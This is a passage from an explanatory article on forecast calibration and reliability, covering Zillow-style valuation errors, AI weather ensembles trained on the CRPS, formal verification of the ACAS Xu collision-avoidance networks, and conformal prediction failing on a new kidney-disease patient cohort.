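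The errors were a problem because they were in the same direction. If each estimate had an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the average error over 9,680 houses would be about 0.1 percent, and the overpayments and bargains would nearly cancel. Errors caused by a change in the whole market don't cancel, and neither do those caused by sellers' choices, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low. Zillow's published results don't separate these two causes.

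A mortgage lender can absorb such an error better than Zillow could. If it has lent 80 percent of the estimate, an 8 percent overvaluation still leaves the house worth more than the debt, whereas Zillow bore the whole difference on every house it bought. But an error shared across estimates would quickly make the lender's confidence scores unreliable. A model with an FSD of 0.06 puts about 90 percent of its estimates within 10 percent of the price. If all its estimates became 8 percent too high, only about 63 percent would fall within that range. A lender that tested its scores on each month's sales would see the drop, but only after making that month's loans.

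## Weather forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Weather forecasters have issued probabilities for decades, and they quickly find out how good those probabilities were. Thousands of weather stations record Tuesday's weather on Tuesday, whereas a lender that refinances a house may never see a sale price to compare with the valuation. Unlike house valuation, weather forecasting has no industry convention for acceptable error. Each user decides how high a probability has to be before acting on it.

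### From one forecast to fifty

Observations of the atmosphere are incomplete, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow into large ones within days. Forecasters therefore run a model many times from slightly different starting states, often with small random changes to the model. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. If 10 of 50 members put Tuesday's maximum temperature above 30 degrees, the ensemble's probability of that event is 20 percent.

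Weather centres in Europe and the United States began running ensembles operationally in 1992, according to Kocsis and Baran's *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). The European one was the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation. Its physics-based ensemble, the usual benchmark for AI models, has 51 members, forecasts up to 15 days ahead and solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid with points about 9 kilometres apart.

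The first neural-network models to rival physics-based forecasts gave only one forecast, not a range. Developers trained them on decades of past weather to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the average is a weak storm covering both tracks, which will not happen. Running several such networks side by side doesn't solve the problem. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the resulting ensembles tend to have too little spread.

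### The continuous ranked probability score

To train a network to produce a realistic range, developers need a score for the whole range. Most use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For an ensemble it is

CRPS = average distance from member to outcome − ½ × average distance between members

where the second average covers every ordered pair of members, including each member paired with itself.

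Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 25 degrees, and the outcome is 21. Their distances from the outcome are 3, 1 and 4, which average 2.67. The members differ from one another by 2, 7 and 5. Each difference counts twice among the nine ordered pairs, so the average difference is 28 ÷ 9 = 3.11, and half of that is 1.56. The score is 2.67 − 1.56 = 1.11 degrees. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error.

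The three members average 21, so a single forecast of 21 would have scored a perfect zero that day. But if the outcome had been 26, the single forecast would have scored 5 and the ensemble 3.44. Over many days, a forecast has the best expected score when its spread matches the real uncertainty.

An equivalent definition connects the CRPS to the Brier score:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[outcome ≤ z])² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of z degrees or less, and the bracket equals 1 if the outcome was z or less and 0 otherwise. At each temperature z, the squared term is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether it will be z degrees or colder. The CRPS adds up these scores over all temperatures.

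Small ensembles score worse than large ones from the same model, because a few members represent a distribution only roughly. The "fair" CRPS corrects for this by averaging the differences only over pairs of distinct members. In the example, that average is 28 ÷ 6 = 4.67, half of it is 2.33, and the score falls to 0.33. This corrected score estimates what an unlimited number of members would have scored. The correction is 0.78 degrees for three members but would be about 0.05 degrees for fifty members with the same average difference.

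The fair version has a flaw in training, where developers often generate only two members at a time to save computing. If one member is exactly right at 21 degrees and the other is at 40, the fair score is zero, as it would be for any value of the second member. Lang and colleagues therefore trained on an "almost fair" mixture, 95 percent fair and 5 percent ordinary. The mixture gives this pair a score of 0.24, which falls as the second member gets closer to 21, so training tends to move it in that direction.

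### How the networks produce different futures

GenCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in repeated passes through the network, guided by the two most recent weather states, until it has a map of the weather 12 hours later. It then uses that map to predict the next 12 hours, and a 15-day forecast takes 30 of these steps. Repeating the process with new noise produces another member of the ensemble, the set of possible forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reported better skill than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets and said that a forecast took 8 minutes.

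ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, needs only one pass through its network per six-hour step. The network draws separate random numbers for each point on its internal grid, and these alter the calculations inside its layers. During training, it produces two or four forecasts from the same starting state, and the almost fair CRPS compares them with the actual weather. The score gets worse if the forecasts are too alike or too different, and training then adjusts how strongly the random numbers affect the calculations.

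Google's next design, the functional generative network (FGN), also trains on the CRPS but adds the noise differently. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) draw only 32 random numbers for each step of each member and apply them across the whole globe. This slightly changes the network's weights, so each member comes from a slightly different model. The team also trained four separate networks and took 14 members from each. The noise represents uncertainty about the weather that the starting data cannot resolve, while the four networks represent uncertainty about the model itself. FGN, the basis of WeatherNext 2, produces a 15-day forecast eight times faster than GenCast. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9 percent of targets in 2023, by 6.5 percent on average.

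The way the noise enters matters because the CRPS scores one place at a time. Two towns might each have a 50 percent chance of heavy rain, and a river authority needs to know whether both would get it at the same time. The CRPS doesn't reward an ensemble for getting this right, but GenCast's training does because it works on whole maps. Alet and colleagues suggest that FGN learns such links anyway, because with only 32 numbers controlling 87 million outputs, the easiest way to get each place right is to model how places vary together. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits the finding that FGN beat GenCast by 8.7 percent on averages over larger areas. FGN also leaves faint honeycomb patterns in some maps.

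### Two checks for overconfidence

A good CRPS doesn't show whether an ensemble is overconfident. The spread-skill ratio gives a quick answer:

spread-skill ratio = typical standard deviation of the members ÷ root-mean-square error of their average

In a calibrated ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so the ratio of the members' spread to the typical error of their mean should be about 1. A ratio below 1 means the members are too close together and the forecast is overconfident. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio for temperatures near the ground over land in 2022. ECMWF's physics ensemble had a ratio of 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 at five days. If errors follow a normal curve, a ratio of 0.7 means a nominal 90 percent range contains the outcome only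 about 75 percent of the time.

The ratio can also exceed 1. Lang and colleagues found too much spread in their AI ensemble's forecasts of pressure patterns about 5 kilometres up. They attributed this to the starting states, which ECMWF perturbs more strongly than an accurate model needs. ECMWF does this to widen the spread of its physics ensemble.

A ratio of 1 can hide opposite faults, such as too little spread in summer and too much in winter. It also doesn't show on which side of the ensemble the outcomes fall. Forecasters use a rank histogram to check this. They sort the members for each case and record where the outcome lands among them. If the members are 18, 20 and 25 and the outcome is 21, the outcome lands in the third of four places. With 50 members there are 51 places, and over many cases the outcomes should fill them equally if the ensemble is calibrated, with about 4 percent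 falling outside the whole ensemble. An overconfident ensemble gives a U shape, because too many outcomes land at the two ends. A hump in the middle indicates too much spread, and a slope indicates bias. Wessel and colleagues found that far more temperatures lay above every member of the physics ensemble than below every member.

An ensemble, like the climatological forecaster described earlier, can pass these tests without being sharp, so researchers also report the CRPS. For example, Kocsis and Baran built a naive forecast from the 50 most recent wind measurements at each station, and it had almost perfect coverage.

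### The systems in use in late 2026

On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running AIFS ENS, its AI ensemble, operationally alongside its physics ensemble (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS ENS generates forecasts about ten times faster than the physics ensemble and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. Version 2, which replaced it on 12 May 2026, was trained with a new score that works at several spatial scales. It runs four times a day on a grid of about 31 kilometres.

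ECMWF had to time that upgrade to match an upgrade of its physics model. AI ensembles still take their starting state from a physics-based system, which combines observations into a complete map of the atmosphere. According to ECMWF, version 1 performed worse when it started from the new physics model's maps. Because ECMWF knew the date of this distribution shift in advance, it could retrain the network on trial data and switch both systems on the same day.

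Google released WeatherNext 3 on 3 September 2026 and uses it in Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant (Google, *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model*, 2026). It issues a new 64-member forecast every hour. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) kept the FGN design but trained two networks instead of four, and they randomly switch off parts of the network in each member to make up for the lost variety. On 2024 weather, the new model improved on WeatherNext 2 by roughly 5 percent for conditions above the surface, which means it can forecast about six hours further ahead at the same accuracy. By December 2026, ECMWF had begun experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

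### Comparisons with physics-based ensembles

| Comparison | Test | Difference in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS ENS design against physics ensemble (Lang and colleagues) | February to September 2024, up to 15 days ahead | 5–20% better for most conditions above the surface, worse in the stratosphere |
| WeatherNext 2 against physics ensemble (Wessel and colleagues) | Land temperature in 2022, 3 days ahead | 25% better |
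| GenCast against physics ensemble (Wessel and colleagues) | Same test | 17% better |
| AIFS ENS version 1 against physics ensemble (Kocsis and Baran) | Wind at 9,246 stations, September to November 2025, 1 to 15 days ahead | About 4% worse |
| WeatherNext 3 against AIFS ENS version 2 (Rasp and colleagues) | July to August 2026, first week | About 10% better above the surface |

The AI ensembles do better in most of these comparisons, and ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports medium-range errors 5 to 15 percent lower for its AI system than for its physics model. The wind result is the exception, which Kocsis and Baran think the AI system's coarser grid may partly explain. An earlier ECMWF evaluation had favoured the AI system for wind in the tropics and most of the northern hemisphere, but it used different stations and a different season. Both raw ensembles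 were overconfident in the 2025 test and scored worse than the naive forecast from recent measurements.

Few weather services issue raw ensembles, however. They first correct them statistically, much as temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence. A common method replaces the members with a bell curve (cut off at zero for wind) whose centre and variance depend on the ensemble's mean and variance:

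centre = a + b² × ensemble mean

variance = c² + d² × ensemble variance

Kocsis and Baran fitted the four constants for each station and lead time to data from the previous 60 days. The corrected forecasts clearly beat the naive forecast up to day 11, and the physics system's advantage over the AI system shrank and was significant mainly in the first four days. In the temperature test, the same kind of correction improved the physics ensemble by 14 percent. WeatherNext 2 was still about 13 percent better than the corrected ensemble, roughly half its lead over the uncorrected one.

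Two details of the temperature test favour the AI models. The physics forecasts date from 2022, before the June 2023 upgrade that gave the ensemble its current 9-kilometre grid. The reference temperatures came from the starting maps of ECMWF's model, the same kind of data that Google used to fine-tune its networks, although Wessel and colleagues report that station measurements confirmed their results. In the 2026 comparison, Google tested its own model over only six weeks, and its researchers warn against reading much into small differences.

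### Record heat and other rare extremes

Average scores mostly reflect ordinary days, so a model could misjudge every record heatwave and still have an excellent CRPS. This is a particular concern for neural networks, because they learn from past weather and may not extrapolate beyond it. A 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm the concern. It tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. All three underestimated how often records would fall and by how much, compared with ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, and the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins.

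In October 2026, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, and Wessel and colleagues both replied that the three models forecast an average of possible futures, while the physics forecast is one possible future and can reach extremes. Testing only on days when records fell also makes any forecast of an average look bad. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each day's maximum temperature a bell curve centred on 36 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, and the record is 40. About 2.3 percent of days break the record, and their average maximum is 40.7, so the central forecast is 4.7 degrees too low on those days. On days above 42 degrees, it is 6.6 degrees too low on average. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though the forecast probabilities are correct. A fair test has to use all days and compare how often records occur with how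 often the forecast probabilities imply they should.

The developers of the newer models had already dealt with the averaging by training networks to produce ensembles. Wessel and colleagues tested two of these models on heat over land in 2022, counting a record whenever the temperature exceeded the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. They divided the number of records that occurred by the number that the forecast probabilities implied. Three days ahead, the ratio was about 0.97 for WeatherNext 2, about 0.95 for GenCast and 1.48 for the raw physics ensemble, which means that 148 records occurred for every 100 its probabilities implied. Between 39 and 45 percent of records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2.

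The statistically corrected physics ensemble shows that a forecast can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for extremes. Its overall spread was about right, but its ratio for records was 0.72, so it predicted nearly 40 percent more records than occurred. The bell curve fitted ordinary days well and put too much probability on extreme ones. The ensemble missed as few records as WeatherNext 2 did, but counting misses doesn't reveal this error because a forecast that predicts too many records will miss few of them.

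Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble, also for 2022, using forecasts made two to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles scored better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time, and for heat their advantage was larger when records were broken by wider margins. For wind, the advantage shrank with wider margins and longer lead times. They also found that an ensemble with better scores for extremes could still predict too many or too few of them in total.

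The two teams disagree about the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it too often predicted records broken by a wide margin. The teams used different grids and baselines and, in their main results, checked the forecasts against different reference data. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, changing only the reference data could reverse the ranking of models.

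The studies are good evidence against the claim that AI forecasts inevitably fail on record heat, but both cover the same year, so many of their records come from the same heatwaves. The evidence for other hazards is thinner. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's rain probabilities were better calibrated than those of its predecessor and the physics ensemble at a threshold of 1 millimetre in six hours. They tested thresholds only up to 4 millimetres because heavier falls were too rare for a reliable test, and left extreme rain to future work. For tropical cyclones, Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) credits the company's forecasts with up to an extra day of warning. WeatherNext 3 made slightly smaller cyclone errors than WeatherNext 2, but its ensemble members tended to be too close together on wind strength and storm size, possibly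 because the larger network had overfitted the limited cyclone data.

### One forecast, many limits

Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for 1,000, and an unprotected frost would destroy fruit worth 10,000. If the probability of frost is p, leaving the orchard unprotected has an expected loss of 10,000p. Protection is the cheaper choice when

10,000p > 1,000, or p > 0.10

In general, a user should act when the probability exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. A second grower with the same crop, whose heating costs 4,000 a night, should act only when the probability exceeds 40 percent.

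Now suppose a calibrated forecast covers 300 nights. It gives a frost probability of 5 percent on 200 nights, 20 percent on 80 and 60 percent on 20, so frost occurs on 10, 16 and 12 of them. The growers' total expenses depend on the threshold they use:

| Cost of protection | Act above 10 percent | Act above 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a night | 200,000 | 280,000 |
| 4,000 a night | 500,000 | 340,000 |

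Each grower does best with their own threshold. If the forecaster issued only "frost" or "no frost", they would have to use one cut-off for both growers, and at least one grower would lose money. A forecaster who gives probabilities doesn't need to know anyone's costs. This works only if the forecast is calibrated, because users compare the stated probability directly with their own thresholds.

The same forecast is still worth more to some users than to others. Alet and colleagues measure this with relative economic value, which is 0 for a user who knows only the long-run frequency of the event and 1 for a user with perfect foresight. In the example, it is 0.38 for the first grower and 0.18 for the second. FGN matched GenCast on this measure for temperatures in the top 0.01 percent of the climate record and did better for equally extreme winds.

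Miscalibration hurts a user only if it moves a probability across that user's threshold for acting. If the forecast gives 8 percent when the real chance is 12 percent, the first grower wrongly leaves the orchard unprotected, while the second would have done so anyway. The physics ensemble forecasts too few heat records, which would matter to someone who wants to act at a 10 percent chance of a record. If the shortage were the same at every probability, that person should act when the ensemble gives about 7 percent.

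Ensemble size also limits the use of very low probability thresholds. With 50 members, raw probabilities move in steps of 2 percentage points, so a user who should act at 1 percent cannot tell 0.5 percent from 1.5 percent. AI models make larger ensembles practical, since an FGN member takes less than a minute on one chip, but extra members help only if the model's extremes are calibrated.

The rule also assumes that protection always works and that the user cares only about average expense. If one frost would bankrupt a grower, they should protect the crop even when the chance of frost is well below 10 percent. Public warnings are harder because a weather service has to choose one threshold for people with very different costs. Google leaves that choice to the authorities. Rasp and colleagues describe WeatherNext as experimental and tell users to defer to official alerts when lives or property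 are at risk.

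## Aircraft collision avoidance and limits that must hold for every input

Lenders and fruit growers can accept a known share of bad estimates because their gains and losses average out over many houses or nights. A collision between two aircraft can't be averaged out in this way, so engineers who work on collision avoidance aim to allow no misses over a stated range of inputs. A mathematical proof about the system can sometimes guarantee this, whereas conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over cases.

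### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 small networks

The usual test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It belongs to the ACAS X family, whose airliner version is meant to replace the system that large passenger aircraft carry now. About once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). It bases the choice on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

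The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, a chain of choices whose results are partly random. They computed a score for each advisory at each point on a grid over the seven quantities. The table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 120 million grid points with five scores each, which still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted to store the scores in less than 120 megabytes, so that the system could run on older flight computers without the slow and expensive certification of new ones.

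They trained a neural network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores. It took up only 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then split the job among 45 networks of about 11,000 parameters each, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one network runs in any situation, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

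### What an error means when the output is a manoeuvre

The system issues whichever advisory has the best score, so the size of a score error matters less than its effect on the ranking. If all five scores are too high by 10, the advisory stays the same. If "strong left" and "strong right" differ by 0.1, an error of 0.2 in one score can reverse the advised turn. When Julian and colleagues trained a network on ordinary squared error, it reproduced only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories. Training with heavier penalties for errors that could change the ranking raised this to 90 to 94 percent.

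Some mistakes are also more dangerous than others. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may be harmless, and an unnecessary turn is mainly a nuisance, but "clear of conflict" in place of a turn could lead to a collision. A network can also differ from the table without being wrong. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final 45 networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.47. Julian and colleagues think the networks sometimes do better because they vary smoothly between grid points, while the table uses the nearest one. But their first set of 45 networks had 1.85 per 10,000, about a quarter more than the table.

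Overall agreement with the table can hide frequent disagreement where it matters most, in the states where the table gives a turn instruction. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the table, state by state. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99 percent of the states where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 percent of those where it gives a turn instruction. If nine states in ten were clear of conflict, the first of these networks would match the table in 94 percent of all states and still differ from it in more than 40 percent of the states with a turn instruction. Some of the mismatch may come from a change of table, since the one in this comparison has nearly four times as many states as the one in the 2018 study.

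### A toy network that passes on average

To illustrate the problem and its repair, suppose a network with a single unit computes max(0, 2x − 0.5) but should return x for any x between 0 and 1. The function max(0, z) is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and each ACAS Xu network in the verification studies contains 300 of them.

At x = 0.25 the output is 0, so the error is 0.25. The error shrinks to zero at x = 0.5, then grows to 0.5 at x = 1. The average error over the whole range is 0.19, which is within a tolerance of 0.3, but the error exceeds that tolerance for every x above 0.8. A tester who only tried values below 0.8 would never see a failure.

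A guardrail can use the network for inputs up to 0.8 and fall back to the exact function above that. The worst error is then 0.3, and the fallback handles only a fifth of the range. But this requires knowing that the network stays within the tolerance at all of the infinitely many inputs below 0.8, which testing cannot establish.

### Bounding the output over a region

Formal verification checks whole regions of input. The crudest method pushes a range through the network. If x lies between 0 and 0.8, then 2x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.1, and setting negative values to 0 gives an output between 0 and 1.1. This range is correct, but it loses the link between the output and x, so it can't rule out an output of 1.1 at x = 0, where the true output is 0.

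Splitting into cases restores the link. If the unit is off, x is at most 0.25 and the output is 0, so the error is at most 0.25. If the unit is on, the output minus x equals x − 0.5, which ranges from −0.25 to 0.3. Both cases meet the tolerance, which completes the proof. For x above 0.8, the same calculation gives counterexamples, such as x = 0.9, where the error is 0.4.

With 300 units there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools are therefore designed to split as rarely as possible. One way is to enclose each unit's output between two straight lines. In the toy network, the output lies below the line 1.375x from 0 to 0.8, so it exceeds x by at most 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. It lies above the line x − 0.25, so it falls short of x by at most 0.25. The two lines prove the limit without a split. In larger networks the gaps between the lines add up from layer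 to layer, and a tool has to split where the resulting bounds are too loose.

### Reluplex and later tools

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) were the first to prove properties of this kind for the ACAS Xu networks. They adapted the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints. Their version allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them later, and splits a unit into cases only after five repairs. They found that splitting about 10 percent of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

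The program checked ten properties. One requires a strong right turn whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Another rules out "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. For each property, the program searches for a violating input and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists.

Proving the first property, about a distant and much slower intruder, took about 110 hours in total for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four. It neither proved nor disproved another property, that the system never orders a strong turn when vertical separation is large. It did find an input for which a network contradicted the lookup table, a discrepancy already suspected from simulations. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network.

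Speed is largely no longer a problem for these small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 186 tasks built from the same ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per task. Three tools solved every task, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. One of these tools, Vibecheck, was built over two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code. Computing only bounds on a network's scores is even faster. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) reports average times of 0.16 to 5.9 seconds per network for three existing tools.

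Larger networks remain harder to verify. The largest in the competition had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, but size is not the only obstacle. The best tool solved 38 of 60 image-classification tasks that the organisers had chosen partly for their difficulty.

Verifiers also contain bugs. In the competition's main track, the fourth-placed tool returned 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner returned one. Rounding is another weakness because most tools assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when running networks. Ladner and colleagues include some tasks with known answers to catch such faults. They eventually want tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

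### A network with a table of exceptions

Verification that a network usually matches the table doesn't make it safe to use alone. In 2021, Damour and colleagues published a hybrid that keeps the table wherever the proof fails. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how it works:

1. The developers divide the input range into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid.
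2. For each box, a verifier works out which advisories the network could issue anywhere inside.
3. If these are consistent with the table's advisories for the box, the network can handle it. If they are not, or the verifier cannot decide, the developers store the table's entries for that box.
4. In flight, a check module first looks for the current input among the stored boxes. If it finds the input there, the system uses the table's entry. Otherwise it uses the network.

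In the toy example with boxes of width 0.1, the network would handle eight boxes and the exact function would handle two. An inconclusive proof only adds a box to the store, which takes more memory but doesn't make the system less safe. Even a poor network would be safe in this design, though its store might grow to nearly the size of the original table. Damour and colleagues fixed the two speeds and the time to loss of vertical separation, which left three inputs and 304,000 boxes.

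Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built a version that checks points instead of boxes. It rounds each input to the nearest grid point, as *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) had already proposed, so the network only receives inputs from a finite list. The developers can then run the network on the whole list and store every case it gets wrong. This method needs no verifier, but it loses the smooth behaviour between grid points that Julian and colleagues credited for their networks' good results.

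Christensen and colleagues tested the design on simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical logic. The horizontal networks were right at 99.65 percent of grid points on average, and together with their exceptions they took up 4.8 megabytes. The vertical networks were right at 97.77 percent, but with their exceptions they took up 223 megabytes, nearly all of it for the exceptions. An answer took less than 60 microseconds on a workstation. The real ACAS Xu covers a far larger range of speeds and distances, and the researchers warn against using these sizes to estimate its size.

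Boniol and colleagues question whether the job needs an approximate answer at all. They compressed the table exactly, using binary decision diagrams, which represent it as a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the input and merge branches that lead to the same results. Each of the five 944-megabyte tables, one per previous advisory, shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes and still gave the original advisory in every state. Julian and colleagues had aimed for 120 megabytes.

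However, the diagrams keep only the winning advisory and drop the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to choose a single manoeuvre when there are several intruders. The German design drops them too. Both designs therefore guarantee the right advisory for one intruder at a known position, and Boniol and colleagues leave the case of several intruders to future work.

### Sensor error

A proof covers the input the system receives, which comes from imperfect sensors. In the original ACAS Xu logic, a filter turns the measurements into several possible states, each with a weight, and the system picks the advisory with the best weighted score. This method makes the advice more robust to noise but doesn't give a worst-case guarantee. It also uses the scores that the exact designs discard.

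A developer can instead require the limit to hold for every true state consistent with the measurement. Suppose the toy network's sensor can be off by 0.05. For a reading of 0.79 the network returns 1.08, but the true value may be 0.74, which makes the error 0.34. Switching to the exact function at 0.75 instead of 0.8 restores the limit of 0.3 for every possible reading. This works only because the sensor error has a firm maximum. If the noise follows a bell curve, it will occasionally exceed any maximum, so the limit will again hold only with some probability.

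No design can keep its advisory the same under every small change in measurement, because somewhere between the states that require a left turn and those that require a right turn, a tiny change must change the advice. Katz and colleagues tested how far each of five inputs could move before the advisory changed. With inputs scaled to a common range, the advisory at one of them stayed the same for changes of up to 0.025 in every quantity, but not for changes of up to 0.05. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a search for regions where the advisory does not change. The search found 125 regions in which one network never gave a wrong advisory, and 52 more in which it never gave particular wrong advisories.

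### A wrong specification

The person who writes the property may also get it wrong, as Katz and colleagues did when they required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated this property. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

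Boniol and colleagues report the opposite problem. When they checked the ten properties on the exact table, four failed for at least one previous advisory, including some that Katz and colleagues had proved for networks. They ask whether the table or the properties that experts expect of it should be considered correct. The two sets of results may conflict less than they appear to. Two of the four properties concern the score of "clear of conflict", which the diagrams don't store, so Boniol and colleagues presumably had to reword them. Katz and colleagues had checked each of the other two on only one network and had failed to settle one of them. The question is still fair, because the hybrid designs treat the table as correct by definition and would reproduce any mistake in it.

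A property that holds for one advisory doesn't guarantee that a sequence of advisories will keep two aircraft apart. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that no proof yet existed that the 45 networks avoid a collision from every starting position. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, had developed a method for such proofs. It calculates a region that contains every position the aircraft could reach, given the advisories the network might issue and the way the aircraft move, and checks whether that region includes a near mid-air collision. The region is deliberately too large, so the method can raise false alarms but cannot miss a collision that its assumptions allow. Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove that the simplified open-source systems avoid collisions, provided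 that the assumptions about how the aircraft fly hold.

### Aviation rules and the operating range

Regulators would have to accept such arguments before a network could replace the table in service. Among the bodies that Christensen and colleagues discuss in detail, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is furthest along, but it was still developing its rules in 2026. Its main guidance is a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue dates from April 2024, and a third was out for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026. They described AS6983, a machine-learning standard from a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, as forthcoming. The US Federal Aviation Administration has issued initial guidance.

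EASA began turning its guidance into regulation with a proposal in November 2025 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid systems and generative AI for later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the framework to the rules for specific areas of aviation.

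The concept paper calls for developers to provide a numerical bound on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data, but says that statistical theory usually gives bounds too loose to be useful for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their design meets this objective with a bound of zero, because it checks every input on the grid. This is their reading of the guidance, not a ruling by EASA, and it depends on treating the grid as the whole set of inputs.

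The guidance ties all such evidence to a declared operating range, called the operational design domain. In a 2026 paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". A limit for "every input" therefore applies to every input in that range, and the developer must state where the range ends. The simplified horizontal system covers intruders up to 56,000 feet away, with both aircraft flying at 200 feet per second. But the ACAS Xu standard requires surveillance of head-on intruders out to about 85,000 feet and covers speeds of up to 600 knots, or roughly 1,000 feet per second.

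The system can easily check at run time whether its inputs are in range, because there are only seven and each has a stated minimum and maximum. The check has to come before the rounding step. Otherwise the system would treat an intruder at 70,000 feet as if it were at 56,000 and return an advisory that no proof covers.

Some conditions that define the operating range are not among the network's inputs. Christensen and colleagues mention definitions that include the weather and the pilot's reaction time. Their own system assumes that every intruder carries equipment that broadcasts its position. An aircraft without this equipment is outside the operating range, but a check on the network's inputs would not detect it, because the aircraft would not produce any inputs.

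## Medical risk prediction when the patients change

A medical risk model's operating range is a population of patients, and a new population can fall outside it even when each measurement looks normal. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, May 2026) reports an extreme example, using five standard classifiers trained to recognise chronic kidney disease. Split conformal prediction converted each classifier's outputs into sets of labels ("disease", "no disease", both or neither) that were meant to contain the correct label for 90 percent of patients, a rate called coverage. Four of the five classifiers met this target on held-out patients from the original source. On patients from a second hospital, coverage fell to between 21 and 25 percent for all five.

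### Five kidney-disease models and 97 new patients

The original data cover 24 clinical and laboratory variables for 400 patients of a hospital in Vellore, India, of whom 250 (62.5 percent) had the disease. Eniolade used 279 patients for training, 60 for calibration and 61 for testing. The second cohort was 97 patients of a Boston hospital, who were ten years older on average, and only 23 (23.7 percent) had the disease. Their records lacked seven of the 24 variables, including appetite, swelling of the feet and several urine findings. Eniolade filled each gap with the typical value from the Indian training data, so those seven variables held no information about individual Boston patients.

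The labels also differed. The Indian records came with a diagnosis, while Eniolade computed the Boston labels from a blood test at each patient's first admission. Doctors normally call reduced kidney function chronic only after it has lasted three months, so some of the 23 may have had a temporary problem.

| Model | Coverage on 61 patients from the original source | Coverage on 97 Boston patients |
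|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 20.6% |
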